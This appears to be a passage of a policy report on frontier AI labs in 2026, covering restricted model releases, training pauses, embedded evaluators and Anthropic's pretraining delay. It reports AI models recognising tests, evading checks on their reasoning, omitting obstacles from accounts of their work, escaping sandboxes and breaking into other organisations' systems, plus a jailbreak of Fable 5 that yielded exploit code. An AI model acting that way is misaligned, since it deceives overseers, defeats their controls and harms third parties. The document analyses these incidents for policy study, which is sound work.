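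The problem had grown by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was published on launch day and has separate sections on biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement, safeguards and the company's own use of the models. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better, in some tests, at evading checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the two new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This candour is useful to outsiders, and publishing on launch day compares well with the 87-day wait for GPT-4o's card. But the findings make the good results elsewhere in the card less reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

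OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* repeatedly compared the new model's scores and costs with those of Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) led with the same comparison. These comparisons confirm that OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers, but they are not evidence that Anthropic's timetable determined the launch date.

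David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was necessary, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to its reliance on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

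Robinson's complaint was about method, and he did not say that any of the 12 launches had too few days of testing or that a rival had set its date. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him calling for the layers of redundancy and slow planning found in nuclear power stations and busy airports, and saying that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed publicly that this central criticism was correct and that practices suited to the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who had helped to popularise the idea of learning from gradual releases, argued that releasing a model can teach a company things it could not learn otherwise, but that releasing one with flaws it already knows about only gets the product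 out sooner. The launch record alone cannot show which kind a given release was.

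## Holding back the most capable models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model so far and said it would not sell it to the public. By the end of September OpenAI and Google had also limited access to new models, and OpenAI had shelved one before release. Restricted release means giving only selected users access to a model or its most dangerous functions. It can cost a company far more than publishing a safety framework. If OpenAI and Google were following Anthropic's example, their decisions would be better evidence of a race to the top than the spread of frameworks is.

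### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) relays the company's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model could find and exploit such flaws by itself, and that only the most skilled human researchers were better at it. If anyone could buy access, attackers might use the flaws before software makers repaired them. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was not making the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities.

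Instead, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April and gave the model to companies and organisations that maintain important software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The partners were to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own products. About 50 took part at first, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

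Outsiders could not verify much of this themselves. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the claims were credible because the largest technology and security companies were cooperating and would soon have exposed false claims. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also announced about 150 new members.

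Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. A summary of the system card, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, describes the restriction as a separate judgement about cyberattacks, which none of the policy's capability thresholds cover. Anthropic therefore gave up sales that the policy allowed. The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the new model's risks, and a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company missed the deadline.

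### The public version and the government's order

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams in the month before the launch.

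Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still learn nothing dangerous. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimated that the safeguards interrupted about 5% of a user's ordinary requests, which then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

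Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

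This is an argument from marginal risk, with models already on the market as the baseline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the same baseline for the whole product, describing its risks as comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. The comparison is fairly convincing for the Amazon jailbreak, because Anthropic tested the specific behaviour and named the models. But Anthropic had rejected this kind of baseline in its 2023 policy.

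The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also interrupted routine programming more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for testing and research. It still objected to how the government had acted. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

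### What the wait cost

On 21 October, Amodei responded on X to Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available only in June. Amodei wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

The decision probably caused a delay of less than four months, because any new model needs some weeks of testing and preparation before it goes on sale. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, when it announced the model, it gave up nine weeks of general sales. It then lost almost three more weeks because of the government's order.

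The size of the lead is also in dispute. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes the writer Ramez Naam's attempt to place Mythos on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Naam concluded that Anthropic's models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz found the comparison useful but still saw Mythos as a break in Anthropic's own trend. If Naam is right, Anthropic had only a small lead in general ability that it could lose by holding Mythos back.

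Anthropic's lead in hacking may have been larger, at least over Chinese developers. In October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was six months after Project Glasswing began, so the partners had useful time to fix flaws. However, the comparison is Anthropic's own, and it does not show how far the company was ahead of OpenAI.

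### Limits at OpenAI and Google

The table compares the main cases. A dash means that the point is not well established.

| Model | Start of restriction | Who had access | Reason given | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | About 50 partners, for defensive work | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, on 9 June |
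| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | About 20 partners | A request from the US government | Planned for the following weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | A small group of testers, for the strongest cyber functions | OpenAI's Critical threshold | A more restricted version began reaching customers the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Selected users | — | — |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Reported 28 September | No public release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, on 17 November |

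The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol are the easiest to explain because OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began with a small group at the government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each partner individually. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted this as the quickest way to a broad release but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Since OpenAI objected to the restriction, it was not copying a rival's good practice.

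GPT-6 Astra is closer to the Mythos case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that it had. In one expert-led test, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

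OpenAI then gave most customers a version with stronger safeguards, which refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for cybersecurity specialists.

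Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Restricted access alone is weak evidence of caution, because companies also limit early access to find faults or manage demand.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a public release planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting such limits. A newer version can evidently lose some of that reliability. OpenAI did not stop releasing more capable models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the report.

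### Whether the rivals were copying

OpenAI was probably working on restricted access before it saw Anthropic's plan for Project Glasswing. Two days after Anthropic announced the project, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced cyber abilities for a small set of partners. OpenAI could hardly have designed and nearly finished such a product in two days, and it already had a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It may still have borrowed some details from Anthropic or brought forward its announcement in response.

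The idea was also older than either programme. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because of its possible dangers. OpenAI released the full model later that year. Many of the researchers involved later moved to Anthropic, so both companies could have been drawing on the GPT-2 decision.

OpenAI's own threshold explains the limits on GPT-6 Astra better than Anthropic's example does. The company defined Critical cyber capability in April 2025, a year before Project Glasswing, and its framework required stronger safeguards for any model that reached it. OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. But the framework did not specify how to divide a model's functions between the public and security specialists, and Anthropic had shown one way to do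 this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

There is better evidence of borrowing in the details of the safeguards. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would take account of four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
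- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Anthropic also announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks 24 hours a day. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system and would use its own 24-hour response programme to investigate new findings. OpenAI did not credit Anthropic, but was probably influenced to some extent, since its measures were similar and came later.

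The June export controls may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example. They showed that a single jailbreak could take a product off the market, so every developer had a commercial reason to want an agreed way to distinguish minor faults from serious ones. Government pressure may also have affected later launches. In June OpenAI was working with the administration on a repeatable process for releasing future models, although it attributed its limits on Astra to its own framework.

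OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page shows that on 6 October the company replaced its single group of partners with three levels of access, for which qualified security teams can apply. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's programme, or the two companies may have found independently that a fixed list of partners excluded too many legitimate users.

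A less flattering explanation for the Mythos decision is that the model was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted it. The company's later terms suggest that capacity was tight. From July, subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and they soon had to pay extra to use it. If Anthropic could not have met public demand in April, the restriction cost it less than Amodei's estimate implies. But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in credits when it could have rationed the model by price, or why OpenAI restricted certain functions of Astra while selling the rest of the model.

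Describing a model as too dangerous to sell also attracts attention. Romero has never been sure whether OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a marketing gimmick, though he leans towards believing that the company was worried. The flaws that partners found with Mythos show that the danger was real in that case. Marketing may still have been a motive, since a truthful warning can also help sell a product.

By September restricted access had become a business in its own right. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. A company can charge defenders for access to its strongest hacking functions while selling a safer version to the public. This costs the company less than withholding a whole model, which may be why the practice spread despite the pressure to release quickly. Amodei's race to the top relies on this kind of market reward. The incentive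 is weaker for dangers where no comparable group of defenders would pay for access.

Fear of liability could have produced the same behaviour. If criminals had used Mythos to attack an operating system, the system's maker would have had the money and determination to fight Anthropic in court. Anthropic's first partners included several of the companies most likely to suffer such attacks. But security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, so Anthropic might have chosen the same partners even if it had not been worried about lawsuits. No company cited liability as a reason, though few would do so in a launch announcement.

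None of this explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because customers might misuse it, whereas OpenAI worried that Astra might act without permission. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave the company a strong reason of its own to take that danger seriously.

### Use inside the company

A company that restricts sales of a model can still use it internally. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the public knew about it, and the system card describes that use as broad and often less closely supervised than use of earlier models. The delay therefore limited Anthropic's potential revenue from the model more than its ability to learn from it or build with it.

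A withheld model can even increase a company's advantage, because its researchers have a tool that their rivals lack. Anthropic kept some of this advantage after Fable 5 went on sale. Mowshowitz reports that the model's safeguards restricted work that might help other companies train frontier models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially hid some of the limits from users, and withdrew those limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Such restrictions could slow dangerous research elsewhere, but they also protect Anthropic's lead.

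In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret development makes it harder for firms to slow down together. Anthropic reduced that problem by announcing Mythos and publishing a system card before offering the model for general sale. Its rivals then knew roughly what Anthropic had built, though they could not see how much the model was speeding up Anthropic's work.

OpenAI acknowledged in September that a model could act without permission during internal development as well as after release. It delayed some of Astra's development while it strengthened its controls, so its precautions went beyond limiting customer access. The model that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale, so restricting its release would not have prevented the attack.

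## Calls to slow down and the delays of autumn 2026

A company that restricts sales of a finished model can keep training the next one. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives began to argue that development itself should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training. OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents, but Anthropic says no incident caused its main delay. Anthropic's delay is therefore a better test of whether a leading company will hold back without being forced to.

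| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Employees of frontier developers publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman soon promises to match its commitment on embedded evaluators |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions, and within days the company pauses work on its most capable models |
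| 29 September | Six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a training delay |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei describes the delay in a second essay, and OpenAI publishes its own statement a few hours later |

The July letter came from people the companies need to keep. In Amodei's account of the race to the top, companies adopt a practice to avoid losing such people, so pressure from staff may have helped persuade executives to slow down. But the attack on Hugging Face in the same month gave them a separate reason to do so.

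### OpenAI's pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from other computers. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that OpenAI was slowing development and releases because of concerns about security and alignment.

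OpenAI paused only part of its training. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at a task. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days after that run went ahead.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, an incident that InfoCom describes as one of a series. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used outside tools. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the decision on 27 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over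 the summer, while Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) linked it to a model's unauthorised internet access. Both describe OpenAI as reacting to something that had gone wrong, though they name different incidents.

It is unclear when the September pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, about eight weeks after the incident.

Other companies had incidents too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several:

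- Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. It found this out by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.
- Meta's Muse model broke into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta blamed a configuration error.
- Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

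Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, reports that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Google is not known to have announced a pause.

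A company whose agents have just attacked another business has strong reasons to stop, with or without competitors, because a second attack could bring lawsuits or government action. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies copy each other's caution. They do count against the strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom claim, since OpenAI stopped some training while its rivals kept releasing models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident.

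### Promises about evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

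Within days, other leaders offered versions of the same idea. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing a bill in the House of Representatives to require embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models, but those talks had begun before the September essay. CNN traced them to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so Anthropic was not the only source of the industry's interest in outside scrutiny.

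Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Researchers from METR had also been inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to the blog Tech Trenches. Their visit began a month before Amodei made the public commitment. They examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

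That is important information about a company's unreleased work, and outsiders could not have obtained it from a system card. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its estimate. Despite OpenAI's promise and its support for a bill, it is unclear whether evaluators with employee-like access have started work there.

The White House accord adds little certainty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. However, an auditor might see only what a company chooses to provide, while an embedded evaluator could look around as an employee does. The companies also signed on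 the same day at the government's invitation, so the signatures are poor evidence that one company's example persuaded the others.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without agreed measurements, a way to report failures to the people affected, and a rule that the company must fix what the testers find. She pointed to finance and aviation, where outside assessments have often had limited effect.

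Her objection is strongest if evaluators are supposed to act as regulators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators are useful even without the power to give orders, because rivals can slow down together more easily when they can see each other's progress. But this works only if the rivals learn what the evaluators have seen, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies will resist sharing the most useful parts.

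### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic moved the planned start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model, when the model learns its basic abilities from a very large collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. He wrote that the delay was not due to an incident or to "a credible concern" that one had occurred.

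The essay describes several steps, each with limits:

| Step | What Anthropic restricts or changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and products already on sale |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety research |
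| Hold on releases | General release of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Models already released |
| Staff moves | The work of more than 100 technical staff | The rest of the teams that improve capabilities |

January is a target, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff had been working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives a larger total, with dozens of engineers already moved and more than 100 others being transferred.

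UA.News also reports that Anthropic used the time to improve its security. The company now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes the weights harder to steal. It has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing other suppliers' software with its own. This work makes the delay more credible, since a company that only wanted to appear cautious would have little reason to rebuild its systems.

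The 14-day wait is an experiment that affects a different part of development. AI companies increasingly use each model to help build its successor, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could accelerate until people no longer understand it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

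The wait slows research more when the new model is a bigger improvement over the old one, which researchers can keep using during the 14 days. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, they lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old pace (14 × 0.2). If it would have doubled their speed, they lose 14 days. They therefore lose little work when each model is a small improvement and much more when AI is speeding up research quickly, which is also when the danger is greatest.

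Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that although the essay suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, it does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which projects used the new model. The exemption could be wide, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its usefulness.

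Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required any of this. Its remaining duties to delay take effect only with a highly capable model, and one sign of such a model is that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress. METR's central estimate is below that level. If progress is twice as fast as a year earlier and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). The top of METR's range gives a factor of about 2.1 (3/1.4). The comparison is rough, because METR measured only well-specified tasks and the policy has a further condition, but it suggests that Anthropic acted before its policy obliged it to, though perhaps not long before.

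### Whether the delay was real

People outside Anthropic never saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches complains, and they will not see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the pause part of the normal cycle. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover, someone inside would expose it. That is a reasonable expectation, because more than a hundred people were changing jobs as part of the plan, but it does not replace an outside check.

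The best evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. Anthropic disclosed there on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could expose the company to legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. Training was not due to start until November, so Anthropic did not invent the explanation after missing a deadline. It could still have known by October that it would not be ready.

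The prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), gives only one reason for the delay, protecting the model's weights against theft, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. Protecting weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so a company that cared only about profit might have accepted this part of the delay too.

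Although Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, Anthropic may have raised its standards partly because of earlier incidents. Its own models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, and OpenAI's September pause had shown how a security weakness could interrupt training. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not a response to an immediate emergency.

### What six weeks cost

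Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's finances also give it reason to hurry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any slowdown would be large.

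The loss could be much smaller than six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI may hardly have changed, though both would have lost ground to Google.

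The cost also depends on how Anthropic used its computers. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it uses them. Leaving a training cluster idle would therefore be extremely expensive, but the company could have avoided most of that expense by using the chips to serve customers or run other experiments.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is almost no evidence of what the delay cost. Investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, so its cost should already have been in the price, and index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to the blog Tech Trenches. The blog still takes the morning's rise of about 7% as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost.

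Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but take other steps to pace development only if the whole industry did. He also concluded that the company's central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. The 14-day wait, announced a month later, restricts that kind of research, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on its rivals doing the same. Either the company had become more willing to act alone, or it considered two weeks too short to threaten the plan.

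### What the rivals did

Products continued to appear throughout the autumn. A dash means that no release in the period is well established.

| Company | Models released or announced, September to early December | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Delayed pretraining of its next model |
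| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Paused training after an incident and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September), and a series of Gemini 4 models ending with Neon (18 November) | Restricted early access to Argon |
| Meta | — | Delayed a Muse model |
| xAI | — | Signed the White House accord |

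Customers would have noticed little restraint at any of the three leading companies. Anthropic's account could still be true, because a model whose pretraining started two months late would probably not have reached the market until well into 2027 even without the delay. The hold on general releases is easier to observe, but Anthropic disclosed it only three weeks after launching Fable 5.2, when customers already had a new product.

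Google seems to have slowed least. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic's wait is meant to slow this process. If Google sees the same process and does not wait, Anthropic's wait will reduce the danger from its own models more than the danger from the industry.

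No rival is known to have matched the pretraining delay by 3 December, but that was only three days after Amodei's essay, too soon to conclude that none will. OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic's first safety framework, and matching a delay would require a much larger sacrifice.

In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman did not offer a new delay, but they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

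They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

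Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people does not set the first limit, name anyone to verify it or specify a penalty for crossing it. OpenAI did publish its own perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive, but this is a modest step toward letting rivals see its progress because outsiders cannot verify them.

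Pachocki had presented the measurement idea on 22 November, eight days before either statement, so OpenAI was not simply answering Amodei. Amodei welcomed the idea in his essay as a step toward a common measure. In this case a leading company praised its rival's practice, though that is far from adopting it. Both companies now accept that a company that slows down by itself is at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI would reduce that disadvantage through standards that companies agree on, and Amodei would do so through law.

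### Too small, or no sacrifice

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks the delay was worth having but far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of six weeks, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect a little. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continued. Amodei's larger claim concerns Anthropic's place in the race, and a company can lose much of its lead even if the field barely slows.

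Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait. If a company kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly improves AI, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He also sees value in practising the method. These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

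The deeper disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without halting development. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to it. On this view, a domestic delay of a few weeks would hardly change the outcome, even if made in good faith.

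Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's strategy depends on the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. He agrees that this largely works for today's systems, but he does not think Anthropic's current practices are adequate for superintelligence.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. The commenter supposed that a fast-moving Anthropic had an 80% chance of developing powerful AI safely and its rivals only a 60% chance. If Anthropic stopped, the rivals would continue and the world would be worse off. This argument has the same weakness as the case for founding the company, because it assumes that Anthropic can judge its own carefulness accurately. It is also an argument against leaving the race, and does not show that a six-week delay is better than a three-month one.

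Tech Trenches doubts the motives as well as the size. It notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have repeatedly appeared close to a product launch or a financial event, and that the November essay came out eleven days after the shares began trading. The blog admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. With so many launches in 2026, some warnings would have fallen near one by chance. Publicity may explain when Amodei wrote about the delay, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay itself, which Anthropic had already disclosed to investors as a possible disadvantage.

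An embedded evaluator could settle part of the argument by examining the original training plan, what the computers did between November and January, and which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic could allow this without publishing any secret technology.

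## Laws that turn company frameworks into duties

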